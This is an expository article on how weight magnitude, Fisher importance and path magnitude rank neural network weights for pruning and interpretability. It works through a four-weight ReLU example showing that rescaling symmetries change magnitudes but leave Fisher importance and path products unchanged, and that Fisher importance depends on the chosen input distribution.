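# Fisher importance and weight magnitude: what invariance under reparameterization shows

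## Two ways to score a weight, and the rescalings that separate them

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and many of them contribute almost nothing to the output. To find the ones that do contribute, researchers need to score the importance of each weight.

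The most common score is weight magnitude, the absolute value of the weight. The main alternative, Fisher importance, uses the Fisher information matrix from statistics, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change. The two scores often disagree. A standard argument for preferring Fisher importance is that rescaling weights together in certain ways changes their magnitudes but not their Fisher importance or what the network computes. But Fisher importance is always an average over a chosen set of inputs, and a different set can change how the weights are ranked.

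### What people use the rankings for

Most rankings of weights are used for pruning, which sets weights to zero to save memory, time and energy. Every pruning method needs a score for each weight to determine the order of removal. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* that the quality of the pruned network depends almost entirely on that order.

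The other use is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what procedure a network has learned by examining its internals. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which almost all weights are zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest. After each training update, they kept only the largest-magnitude entries of every weight matrix and zeroed the rest. The parts of the network that performed a given simple task were then roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. One of them, which decides whether a quoted string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. These models were selected by magnitude throughout training, so they could adapt to the rule. For a finished network trained without it, there is no similar reason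 to expect that the largest weights are the ones to keep.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from a finished network instead. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces, optimised so that any one input needs only a few of them and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, with little effect on the output. A piece that is important for one input may be useless for the next. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, recover only the pieces that process inputs of interest, such as code in the web-styling language CSS, and group everything else into one catch-all component. Part of the field therefore already treats the importance of weights as dependent on the input.

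### Magnitude and Fisher importance

Weight magnitude can be computed in seconds from the weights alone, without any data. The rationale for using it as a score is that zeroing a small weight moves the network only a short distance in weight space. But users care about how much the outputs change, and equal changes to two weights need not affect the outputs equally.

To measure the change in outputs, it helps to treat the network as a source of probabilities. Given an input x and weights θ, it assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each possible output y. A language model does this explicitly for the next word. For a network that predicts a single number, one can imagine a bell curve centred on the prediction. The usual measure of how far one distribution p lies from another, p′, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

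KL(p ‖ p′) = the average, over y drawn from p, of log( p(y) / p′(y) )

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, though for small changes the asymmetry is negligible.

Now change the weights by a small vector d. The KL divergence between the old outputs and the new ones starts at zero, its lowest possible value, so it has no first-order term in d, and the leading term is quadratic. Averaged over inputs, it is

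average KL ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

where F is the Fisher matrix:

F = the average, over x from q and y from p(y | x, θ), of g gᵀ, with g = ∇ log p(y | x, θ)

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, and q is the distribution of inputs. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) makes explicit that the average over outputs uses the model's own predictions, while the average over inputs uses q, which does not come from the model. In practice q is usually a sample of training data.

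Setting the single weight w_k to zero is the change d that equals −w_k in position k and zero elsewhere. The formula then gives ½ w_k² F_kk, where F_kk is the k-th diagonal entry of F. Fisher importance is twice that:

I_k = w_k² F_kk

Fisher importance combines how far a weight must move to reach zero with how sensitive the predictions are to that movement. The approximation can fail because F describes the network at its current weights, and the weight may be far from zero. Berman and colleagues define importance as a distance between the original network and the pruned one, measured with the Fisher matrix. If F is diagonal and constant, and the path runs straight along the one weight, this distance is |w_k| times the square root of F_kk. That is the square root of Fisher importance, so it ranks weights identically.

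The name "Fisher" covers several related scores, and mixing them up causes some of the confusion in this literature. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, started from the increase in training loss rather than the KL divergence. They dropped the first-order term, assuming that training had reached a local optimum, and replaced the second derivative of the loss with the mean squared gradient. Their score is half the squared weight times that mean. It has the same form as half of I_k, but its gradients use the outputs recorded in the data, while the Fisher matrix uses outputs drawn from the model. The version with recorded outputs is called the "empirical Fisher", and it agrees with the real one when the model's predictions match the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation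 for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that in general it does not capture the curvature that people want from it.

*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) departs further by dropping the factor of w_k² and scoring the parts of language models by the mean squared gradient alone. Berman and colleagues object that, under this score, a weight with large curvature and almost no magnitude is protected from pruning, even though such a weight is nearly pruned already. The score also has a problem with rescaling, which the worked example below shows.

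### Rescalings that change nothing

A weight's magnitude depends partly on the units of its input. Suppose a linear model predicts house prices from floor area. Changing the units from square metres to square centimetres shrinks the best-fitting weight by a factor of 10,000, although floor area matters as much as before. Li, Sattar and colleagues (2020) proved the general version in *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning*. When the features are rescaled and the model is the best fit to the whole population, the weight's magnitude changes, but the increase in loss from removing it stays the same. So does a score made of the squared weight times the second derivative of the loss. The result fails when there are more weights than training examples, because training then produces a different model after the features are rescaled.

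The same kind of rescaling is possible between the layers of a neural network, without changing the data or retraining. Three forms of it matter here.

The first rescaling applies to the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). So one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds to its input) by c, and divide its outgoing weights by c, without changing what the next layer receives. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives the full rule for deep networks. The rule assigns each hidden unit its own positive factor λ, multiplies the weight from unit a to unit b by λ_b/λ_a and the bias of b by λ_b, and fixes the factors at the network's input and output at 1. The network computes the same function for any choice of factors. A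 network with a thousand hidden units therefore has a thousand free scales, and the set of all weight settings reachable by these rescalings is the network's orbit.

Not every network allows this rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, lists only a change of sign for the tanh unit, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, and this leaves magnitudes unchanged. Many recent language models use neither unit. Their feed-forward layers use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies one set of signals by another, called the "gate". *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) points out that these layers still allow the reciprocal scaling, since one can multiply the weights that produce a channel by c and divide the weights that take it as input by c, leaving the gate unchanged.

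Normalization layers give a more lopsided freedom. Such a layer subtracts the mean of the signals it receives and divides by their standard deviation, to keep them in a steady range during training. Doubling the weights w that feed it doubles the signals and the standard deviation alike, and the factor cancels: f(cw) = f(w) for any positive c. No other weight has to compensate. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) takes this equation as the definition of scale-invariance. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, shows that it holds for the common kinds of normalization, with a difference in how much one must scale together. Batch normalization computes its statistics separately for each unit, so each unit's incoming weights can have their own factor. Layer normalization pools all the units in a layer, and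 the whole weight matrix must scale by one factor. Magnitude can still rank weights within a group that scales together, but comparisons between groups depend on an arbitrary choice. (Batch normalization uses stored statistics once training is over, so anyone who rescales a finished network has to rescale those as well.)

If a rescaling multiplies w by c, the same relative change in w is c times larger in absolute terms, so the gradient is divided by c. The product of weight and gradient therefore stays the same, and so does Fisher importance, which is the average square of that product.

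Attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between words, has the largest family of rescalings. Each attention head uses matrices W_Q and W_K to turn every word's representation into a query and a key. The inner product of a query and a key determines how much one word draws on another. This depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c, biases included, leaves the output unchanged. The matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what information the head passes on, can be rescaled in the same way.

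Rescaling by a single factor c is a special case of a change of basis. As Zhao and colleagues set out, one can take any invertible matrix G and replace W_Q with W_Q G⁻¹ and W_K with W_K Gᵀ, leaving the product unchanged. Likewise, with a separately chosen G, one can replace W_V with W_V G⁻¹ and W_O with G W_O. Unlike rescaling, a general G replaces each weight with a mixture of several, so no new weight corresponds to a given old one, and there is no matching weight whose importance could be compared. Fisher importance has the more limited property of invariance under rescaling.

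Real architectures restrict this family somewhat. Many models mark word order by rotating queries and keys in two-dimensional planes, a technique called rotary position embedding. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that any rotation applied to the queries and keys must commute with those rotations, which leaves only a separate rotation in each plane. Scaling by c is still possible, and rotary embedding does not restrict the W_V–W_O pair. When several query heads share one key-value head to save memory, they must also share the change of basis.

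Engineers sometimes rescale weights like this on purpose. Kim cites methods that even out the ranges of weights in adjacent layers, or shift scale from activations into weights, before storing a model at lower numerical precision. Two copies of a model can therefore give the same answers even though sorting by magnitude ranks their weights differently.

### An example with four weights

A tiny network shows the effect in full. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

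f(x) = v1 ReLU(u1 x1) + v2 ReLU(u2 x2)

with u1 = 2, v1 = 3, u2 = 4 and v2 = 1. The output carries Gaussian noise with variance 1, so the model's distribution for y is a bell curve of unit width centred on f(x).

Up to a constant, log p(y | x) is −½(y − f)², and its derivative with respect to a weight w is (y − f) ∂f/∂w. Under the model's own predictions (y − f)² averages 1. The Fisher entry for w is therefore the average of (∂f/∂w)² over inputs. For u1 the derivative is v1 x1 when x1 is positive and zero otherwise. Let m1 be the average of x1² over all inputs, with inputs where x1 is not positive counting as zero, and define m2 in the same way from x2. Then:

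Fisher entry of u1 = v1² m1 = 9 m1, so its importance is 2² × 9 m1 = 36 m1

Fisher entry of v1 = u1² m1 = 4 m1, so its importance is 3² × 4 m1 = 36 m1

The same steps give 16 m2 for both u2 and v2. The ties make sense because cutting either of a unit's connections silences it. They also follow from the symmetry. *Neural Mechanics* (2020), a study of how symmetries constrain training, reports that under a reciprocal rescaling, the total of weight times gradient is the same on both sides of the pair. With one weight on each side, each total is a single term, and squaring and averaging it gives the two weights equal importance. If a unit had many incoming weights, the total would be split unevenly among them.

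The approximation is exact in this network, though generally not in deep networks. Removing unit 1 changes the output by 6 x1 whenever x1 is positive, and the KL divergence between two unit-width bell curves is half the squared distance between their centres. The average divergence is therefore 18 m1, which is half of 36 m1.

Rescaling unit 1 by a factor of 1/4 gives u1 = 0.5 and v1 = 12. The product is still 6, and the function is unchanged. The Fisher entry of u1 rises to 144 m1 while u1² falls to 0.25, so the importance of u1 is again 36 m1. The importance of v1 is also 36 m1, since v1² is 144 and the Fisher entry of v1 is 0.25 m1.

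| Weight | Magnitude before | Magnitude after | Fisher importance, before and after | If m1 = m2 = 1 | If m1 = 0.1, m2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 2 | 0.5 | 36 m1 | 36 | 3.6 |
| v1 | 3 | 12 | 36 m1 | 36 | 3.6 |
| u2 | 4 | 4 | 16 m2 | 16 | 16 |
| v2 | 1 | 1 | 16 m2 | 16 | 16 |

The rescaling changes the order by magnitude, from largest to smallest, from u2, v1, u1, v2 to v1, u2, v2, u1. Pruning the smallest weight therefore removes v2 and silences unit 2 in the first version, but removes u1 and silences unit 1 in the second. With m1 = m2 = 1, the average KL divergence is 8 in the first case and 18 in the second, although the two versions compute the same function before pruning. The Fisher entry alone also changes with the rescaling. The entry for u1 rises from 9 m1 to 144 m1, and the entry for v1 falls from 4 m1 to 0.25 m1. With m1 = m2 = 1, ranking the four weights by Fisher entry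 gives exactly the reverse of their order by magnitude, both before and after the rescaling. Only the product of the squared weight and its Fisher entry is invariant.

The example so far favours Fisher importance, but the figures 36 and 16 assume that m1 = m2 = 1. If x2 equals 1 on every input, while x1 equals 1 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest, then m1 = 0.1 and m2 = 1. The weights of unit 1 now have importance 3.6 and those of unit 2 have importance 16, so the Fisher ranking has reversed, even though the network and its weight magnitudes are unchanged. The ranking reverses when m1 falls below 4/9 of m2.

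The flip reflects a real difference in damage. On these inputs, silencing unit 1 does less damage on average, 1.8 against 8, because x1 is rarely active. Someone who cares about the rare inputs where x1 is active might still want to keep the unit, and the weights alone can't determine whether those inputs matter. Multiplying the squared weight by its Fisher entry made the score independent of the coordinates in which the network is written, but the score now depends on q, the chosen distribution of inputs. Does independence from coordinates make the score the right measure of which weights matter, if the ranking remains open until someone chooses q?

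## The case for measuring importance in the Fisher metric

Defenders of Fisher importance start from the reason for ranking weights, which is to prune a network while preserving its outputs. If two weight settings give the same outputs on every input, a score that ranks their weights differently must partly reflect something other than those outputs. Kim turns this into a general test, under which a measurement of what a network computes should stay the same when someone rewrites the weights without changing the function.

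Deleting a weight turns one function into another, and the size of that change depends only on the two functions. A weight's importance can therefore be judged from functions alone, even though the weight itself is part of only one way of writing a function down. A rescaling symmetry pairs each weight in one version of a network with a weight in the other that differs from it by a positive factor. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, and zero times any factor is zero, so if one deletes a weight from one version and its partner from the other, the two pruned networks still compute the same function. The damage is the same in both versions, however one measures it, although the magnitudes of the two deleted weights can differ by any positive factor.

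Kim's experiments show what can go wrong with a score that fails the test. Some pruning methods rank attention heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Kim proved that, as long as the gradients are not zero, rescaling alone can put the heads in any order. In one of 14 pruning tests, Kim used two versions of an ELECTRA language model trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. The versions had different weights but made identical predictions. Kim used the gradient scores to choose 22 heads to remove from each version, and the two selections differed in four heads. After pruning, one version classified 94.84% of the reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. The failure comes from using the gradient on its own, without the weight that multiplies it in Fisher importance.

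### From the KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

The most direct way to rank weights would be to delete each one in turn and measure the damage, but a large model has billions of them. Fisher importance instead estimates the damage from gradients. The formula ½ dᵀFd comes from expanding the KL divergence, which is why the Fisher matrix F appears in it.

Take one input x and change the weights from θ to θ + d. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs is

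KL = the average, over y from p(y | x, θ), of log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, θ + d)

For small d, a Taylor series gives

log p(y | x, θ + d) ≈ log p(y | x, θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀSd

where g is the gradient of the log-probability, as before, and S is its matrix of second derivatives. Substituting this into the first line leaves

KL ≈ −(average g)ᵀd − ½ dᵀ(average S)d

The first term is zero. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so weighting it by p and summing over all outputs gives the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

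Differentiating the identity "average g = 0" once more gives the second term. The weights enter both through p and through g, and the product rule gives average(ggᵀ) + average(S) = 0. So −S averages to the same matrix as ggᵀ, and

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ(average ggᵀ)d

Averaging the middle matrix over inputs from q gives F. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives the same result by taking the second derivative of the KL divergence at d = 0.

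Both steps require y to be drawn from the model's own distribution. If y came from recorded data, the average of g would be the negative gradient of the training loss, which is zero only where training has fully converged. This is one reason the empirical Fisher can differ from the true one.

The expansion works well for small changes. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes to the internal activations of 11 language models and compared the measured KL divergence with the quadratic prediction. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This supports the mathematics more than its use in pruning, since Picozzi changed activations rather than weights, and only slightly.

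### How the matrix changes under rescaling

Let D be a diagonal matrix of positive factors that describes a rescaling symmetry, so that the weights Dθ compute the same function as θ. This is true for every θ, so the log-probabilities agree as functions of θ:

log p(y | x, θ) = log p(y | x, Dθ)

Differentiate both sides with respect to θ. By the chain rule, each derivative on the right picks up the corresponding factor from D:

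g(θ) = D g(Dθ)

Now multiply each side by its own transpose and average. The two versions assign the same probabilities to every output, and q has not changed, so both averages run over the same inputs and outputs:

F(θ) = D F(Dθ) D

On the diagonal this reads F_ii(θ) = D_i² F_ii(Dθ). The new weight is D_i θ_i, and therefore

(D_i θ_i)² F_ii(Dθ) = θ_i² F_ii(θ)

The squared weight gains a factor of D_i² and the Fisher entry loses it.

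The network with four weights confirms this. For unit 1, with the weights in the order u1, v1 and a semicolon between rows, the Fisher matrix is

m1 × [9, 6; 6, 4] when u1 = 2 and v1 = 3

m1 × [144, 6; 6, 0.25] when u1 = 0.5 and v1 = 12

The factors in D are ¼ for u1 and 4 for v1. Multiplying 144 by (¼)² gives 9, multiplying 0.25 by 4² gives 4, and multiplying the off-diagonal 6 by ¼ × 4 = 1 leaves it unchanged.

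Leaving out the squared weight breaks the invariance, and summing the entries over larger parts of a network, as in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, does not restore it. If the parts are the two hidden units of the example and m1 = m2 = 1, unit 1 scores 9 + 4 = 13 and unit 2 scores 1 + 16 = 17, so unit 1 would be removed first. After the rescaling, unit 1 scores 144.25, so unit 2 would be removed first. Removing unit 1 does more than twice as much damage as removing unit 2 (18 against 8), so the first ranking is wrong. The second is right only by chance, since other rescalings can give unit 1 any score of 12 or more.

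### Where the argument came from

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) introduced the first pruning score of this kind, aiming to move beyond the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency" rather than to achieve invariance. Saliency here means the increase in training error when a weight is deleted. The paper expands the error as a Taylor series and ignores interactions between deleted weights. It also drops the first-order term, on the grounds that training has converged, and all terms beyond second order. This leaves the loss-sensitivity score, which is half the squared weight times the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Computing all these second derivatives takes about as much computation as computing a gradient.

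Optimal Brain Damage tested its importance score on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable parameters and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting the parameters with the lowest scores raised the training error much less than deleting those with the smallest magnitudes, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The sum of the scores predicted the error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the prediction failed because it neglected interactions between parameters and higher-order terms. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters before its performance on either the training or the test data changed noticeably.

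The case for the score was that it predicted damage better than magnitude did. Rescaling was unlikely to come up, because the network's S-shaped units do not generally allow it. In networks that do allow rescaling, the score is invariant. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) could not find a proof of this in the literature, so they gave a short one in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. The loss of a rescaled network equals the loss of the original, and differentiating that equality twice gives H(θ) = D H(Dθ) D for the matrix H of second derivatives. The rest of the proof is the same as for the Fisher matrix. In the four-weight network with loss ½(y − f)², the second derivative with respect to u1 averages v1² m1 whatever the recorded outputs are. The loss-sensitivity score of u1 is therefore ½ × 4 × 9 m1 = 18 m1, half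 its Fisher importance.

Invariance became an explicit goal in work on training. Ordinary gradient descent follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of distance in weight space, and that distance depends on how the network is parameterized. In the example, u1 and v1 affect the function only through their product, which a small gradient step changes by an amount proportional to u1² + v1². That sum is 13 in the first version and 144.25 in the second, so the same network learns about eleven times as fast after rescaling. In 1998 the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari proposed the natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F to give the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of KL divergence. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* explains that the gradient and F both depend on the parameterization, but the KL divergence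 depends only on the predictions, so the direction in which the predictions move is invariant. Zhao and colleagues add that steps of finite size make this invariance slightly inexact.

The best-known use of rescaling as an objection concerns flat minima. Many researchers have suspected that a network does well on new inputs if training ends somewhere flat, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most definitions of flatness cannot support this. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the second derivatives of the loss and can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. If flatness is instead defined as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss is nearly constant, every minimum in such a network is infinitely flat. In the four-weight example, if the data match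 the model's predictions, the largest curvature among unit 1's two weights is 13 m1 before the rescaling and 144.25 m1 after it. Both versions respond to new inputs in the same way, so a number that differs between them cannot explain how well they do.

Defenders of Fisher importance make the same argument against magnitude. The parallel is imperfect because performance on new inputs is a property of the whole function, while importance is a property of a single weight. The deletion argument fills that gap, because the damage from deleting a weight also stays the same under rescaling. Magnitude changes under rescaling, so it cannot be the damage itself, though it could still correlate with the damage in the networks that training produces.

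Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, wanted a measure of a network's complexity that would survive this criticism. Their Fisher–Rao norm is

‖θ‖² = θᵀFθ

Written out, this is the sum of θ_i θ_j F_ij over all pairs of weights, and the terms with i = j are the Fisher importances. For ReLU networks without biases, they found a formula for the norm in terms of the outputs. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 it becomes

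θᵀFθ = (L + 1)² × the average of f(x)²

where L is the number of hidden layers. The right-hand side depends only on the function and on q. Any two weight settings that compute the same function therefore have the same norm, even if no rescaling leads from one to the other. Individual weights need a rescaling to pair them up before one can compare their importance at all.

The formula also shows that an invariant estimate can be far off. Setting d = −θ deletes every weight, and ½ dᵀFd then predicts a KL divergence of ½(L + 1)² times the average of f². With every weight deleted, the network outputs zero, so the true divergence is ½ times the average of f². The prediction is too high by a factor of 4 with one hidden layer and 121 with ten. The error comes from applying an approximation for small changes to a large one. Invariance removes the arbitrariness of the coordinates but not this error,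 which is the same in every rescaled version of the network.

### Chentsov's theorem

Other measures are also invariant under rescaling, so invariance alone does not justify choosing the Fisher metric. For example, the sum of the squared differences between the old and new output probabilities is the same for every rescaled version of a network, since it depends only on the outputs. The reason to prefer the Fisher metric comes from a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov about what counts as a real difference between two probability distributions.

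The theorem concerns distributions over a finite number of outcomes, all with positive probability. A Riemannian metric on such distributions gives a squared length to every small change in the probabilities. It may give the same change different lengths at different starting points. The Fisher metric gives a change of δ_i in each probability p_i the squared length

the sum over outcomes i of δ_i² / p_i

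In *Invariant metric under deformed Markov embeddings with overlapped supports*, Matsuzoe and Takatsu (2019) describe the Markov embeddings, the maps that the metric must be invariant under. A Markov embedding replaces each outcome i with its own group of new outcomes and divides the probability of i among them according to a fixed distribution Q_i. The groups do not overlap, and together they contain all the new outcomes. The distribution p becomes the sum of p(i) Q_i over all i.

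For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and after each heads we roll a fair die and record whether the result is at most 2. The three possible outcomes have probabilities p/3, 2p/3 and 1 − p. The die roll adds no information about the coin, so two slightly different coins should be as hard to tell apart as before. Whether the coin landed heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about p.

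If p changes by a small amount δ, the squared Fisher length of the change is δ²/p + δ²/(1 − p). With the die, the first term splits into (δ/3)²/(p/3) and (2δ/3)²/(2p/3), which are one third and two thirds of δ²/p, so the total stays the same. The sum of squared differences does change, from 2δ² for the coin alone to 14δ²/9 with the die. By this measure, adding a roll that has nothing to do with the coin makes the two coins more alike.

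The theorem applies to a family of symmetric quadratic rules for squared length, one for each number of outcomes, that vary continuously with the distribution. If every Markov embedding preserves these lengths, so that a small change has the same length before and after the embedding, then every rule is the Fisher metric times a constant λ that is the same for every number of outcomes. This uniqueness holds for the whole family of rules linked by the embeddings, since many other metrics are possible on one set of outcomes taken alone.

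A network's Fisher matrix is this metric carried back to the weights. If the weights change by d, the probability of each output y changes by about p(y) gᵀd. Squaring this change, dividing by p(y) and summing over y gives the average of (gᵀd)² over the model's own outputs, which is dᵀ(average ggᵀ)d. A language model fits the theorem's conditions well because its vocabulary is finite and its usual output function gives every word a positive probability. The Gaussian outputs of the four-weight example need one of the extensions to continuous outcomes that Matsuzoe and Takatsu mention.

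The unknown constant λ doesn't affect the ranking of weights because it multiplies every score equally. Replacing the KL divergence with another smooth divergence would also leave the ranking unchanged, provided the new one is zero only for identical distributions and respects Markov embeddings. Its leading term for small changes must also be a multiple of the Fisher metric, so it gives the same scores up to a constant factor. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) derives the same uniqueness result from a different requirement, roughly that processing the outcomes can never increase the length of a change.

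The theorem is persuasive only to someone who accepts that requirement, which treats outcomes as bare labels. For a language model, moving one percentage point of probability from "big" to "large" has the same length as moving it from "safe" to "lethal", if the starting probabilities match. Someone who cares much more about the second change has a reason to use a different measure, and the theorem does not show that they are wrong to do so. It shows that the Fisher metric is the only choice for someone who cares only about statistical distinguishability. It also deals with the outputs for one input at a time, so the average over q is not part of it.

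### Directions of zero length

The first objection to using F as a measure of length is that it gives some non-zero changes zero length. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) points out that the Fisher matrix is singular for networks with more weights than they need, so Fd = 0 for some non-zero d. A Riemannian metric has to give every non-zero change a positive length, so F is not a valid metric on the space of weights. Dinh and colleagues made a similar observation about any metric based on a network's behaviour, because rescaling produces a continuous line of settings that all behave alike.

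The example shows where the zeros come from. Increasing u1 by a small percentage and reducing v1 by the same percentage keeps the product u1v1 the same, to first order. At u1 = 2 and v1 = 3, this is the direction d = (2, −3). Applying the Fisher matrix of unit 1 gives

m1 × (9 × 2 − 6 × 3, 6 × 2 − 4 × 3) = (0, 0)

In the rescaled version the corresponding direction is (0.5, −12), which also has zero length because 144 × 0.5 − 6 × 12 and 6 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 12 are both zero. Unit 2 has a zero-length direction too, so at least two independent directions in the four-dimensional weight space have zero length under F.

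Defenders of the Fisher metric count it as a merit that F gives zero length to a move along the orbit, because such a move leaves every output unchanged. Euclidean distance gives the direction (2, −3) a length of √13, about 3.6, even though the change has no effect on the outputs. Any other valid metric on the weights would also have to give it a positive length. Liang and colleagues note that the directions F sends to zero are those that leave the model's distribution unchanged, to first order. On this view, F measures distance between the functions that the weights compute, not between the weight settings themselves, and several settings can compute the same function.

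Deleting u1 changes u1 alone, and the Fisher entry for that direction is 9 m1. A change has zero Fisher length only if the two weights change together in the right proportion, so zero-length directions do not make single weights look safe to delete.

The singularity is a problem for methods that use F⁻¹, such as the natural gradient, because a singular matrix has no inverse. Practitioners usually add damping, a small constant on the diagonal, but Kristiadi and colleagues object that a damped matrix no longer measures change in the outputs. The same problem affects the new definition of flatness that Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) propose in answer to Dinh and colleagues in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*. They multiply the second derivatives of the loss by F⁻¹ and take the trace, so the rescaling factors cancel. This requires an F with no zero-length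 directions. They assume that F has none near any minimum, but it does have them in a ReLU network with the rescaling symmetry. Fisher importance avoids this problem because it only multiplies by F.

The length along the orbit is zero for every choice of q, because the outputs are the same on all inputs. A length can also be zero only because of which inputs q contains. If x1 is never positive on those inputs, then m1 = 0, every change to unit 1 has zero length, and both of its weights have zero importance. Deleting either weight would still change the output by 6x1 on any input with a positive x1.

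## Invariant scores that need no data

Fisher importance is zero in that last case because of the inputs in q, not because of anything in the network. A score computed from the weights alone cannot fail in this way. Weight magnitude is such a score, but it changes under rescaling, whereas the product of unit 1's two weights stayed at 6. Scores built from such products are invariant under rescaling and require no input distribution.

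### Paths instead of weights

A path through a network starts at an input, follows connections from unit to unit, and ends at an output. The path lifting Φ(θ) has one coordinate per path, the product of the weights along it. Biases are covered by additional paths that start at a hidden unit and have its bias as their first factor. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) gives the example of the one-unit network u ReLU(vx + w), which has two paths, with products uv and uw.

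ReLU rescaling leaves every coordinate unchanged because a path that enters a hidden unit also leaves it, so the unit's factor λ cancels. If the path starts at the unit, the factor on its bias cancels the same way.

The output follows from the path lifting once one knows which paths are active. A path is active on an input x if every ReLU along it has a positive output. For a network with one output,

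f(x) = the sum, over paths active on x, of the path's product times the input it starts from

with 1 in place of the input for a path that starts at a bias. In the four-weight example Φ is (6, 4), and the output is 6x1 if x1 is positive plus 4x2 if x2 is positive. Rescaling doesn't affect which paths are active either.

The path lifting does not quite determine the function. One also needs the signs of the weights. Gonon and colleagues compare ReLU(x) with −ReLU(−x). Each is a network with a single path, and the products 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are equal, but ReLU(x) is non-zero only for positive x and −ReLU(−x) only for negative x. The path lifting is also too long to write out for a real network. Lebeurrier and colleagues count on the order of 10⁵³ paths in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights.

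### Path magnitude and its guarantee

Gonon and colleagues score a single weight by its path magnitude, the sum of the absolute products of all the paths that run through it. The sum over all paths in the network is the path norm, and deleting a weight reduces the path norm by exactly that weight's path magnitude. In the example, u1 and v1 have path magnitude 6, and u2 and v2 have path magnitude 4, both before and after the rescaling.

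Nobody has to list the paths to compute this. As Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, explain, one can replace every weight with its absolute value and feed the network an input of all ones. Every signal is then non-negative, so the ReLUs pass everything on, and the outputs add up to the path norm. (Units that pick the largest of several signals need replacing with plain sums first.) Each path through a weight contributes an amount proportional to the weight's absolute value, so multiplying the weight by the derivative of the path norm gives the total for those paths:

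path magnitude of w = w × the derivative of the path norm with respect to w

In the example, the path norm is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10. Its derivative with respect to u1 is 3, so the score of u1 is 2 × 3 = 6. Gonon and colleagues computed this score for all the weights in ResNet-18 in 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for weight magnitude. A rough estimate of the loss-sensitivity score took 51 milliseconds with one image and 155 milliseconds with 128 images.

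Path magnitude also comes with a guarantee. If one deletes a set of weights, then for every input x

the change in the output ≤ max(1, the largest |x_j|) × the sum of the deleted weights' path magnitudes

The proof moves the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones. For a fixed x, units switch on or off only finitely many times. Between switches, the output is a linear function of Φ, with coefficients no larger than the largest input coordinate, or 1 for paths that start at a bias. Each path's product only increases or only decreases, so the sizes of its changes between switches add up to the size of its total change. The argument requires that no weight changes sign, and setting a weight to zero satisfies this.

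Deleting u1 changes the output by 6x1 when x1 is positive, so the bound is exact whenever x1 is at least 1 and no other coordinate is larger. Deleting v1 as well doesn't change the output any further, but the bound doubles to 12 because it includes their shared path twice. Fisher importance has no comparable guarantee. It relies on an approximation for small changes. In a network with ten hidden layers, that approximation overestimated the effect of deleting every weight by a factor of 121.

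### How it relates to Fisher importance

The Fisher importances in the example were 36 m1 and 16 m2, which are 6² m1 and 4² m2. For every weight of unit k, therefore,

Fisher importance = (path magnitude)² × m_k

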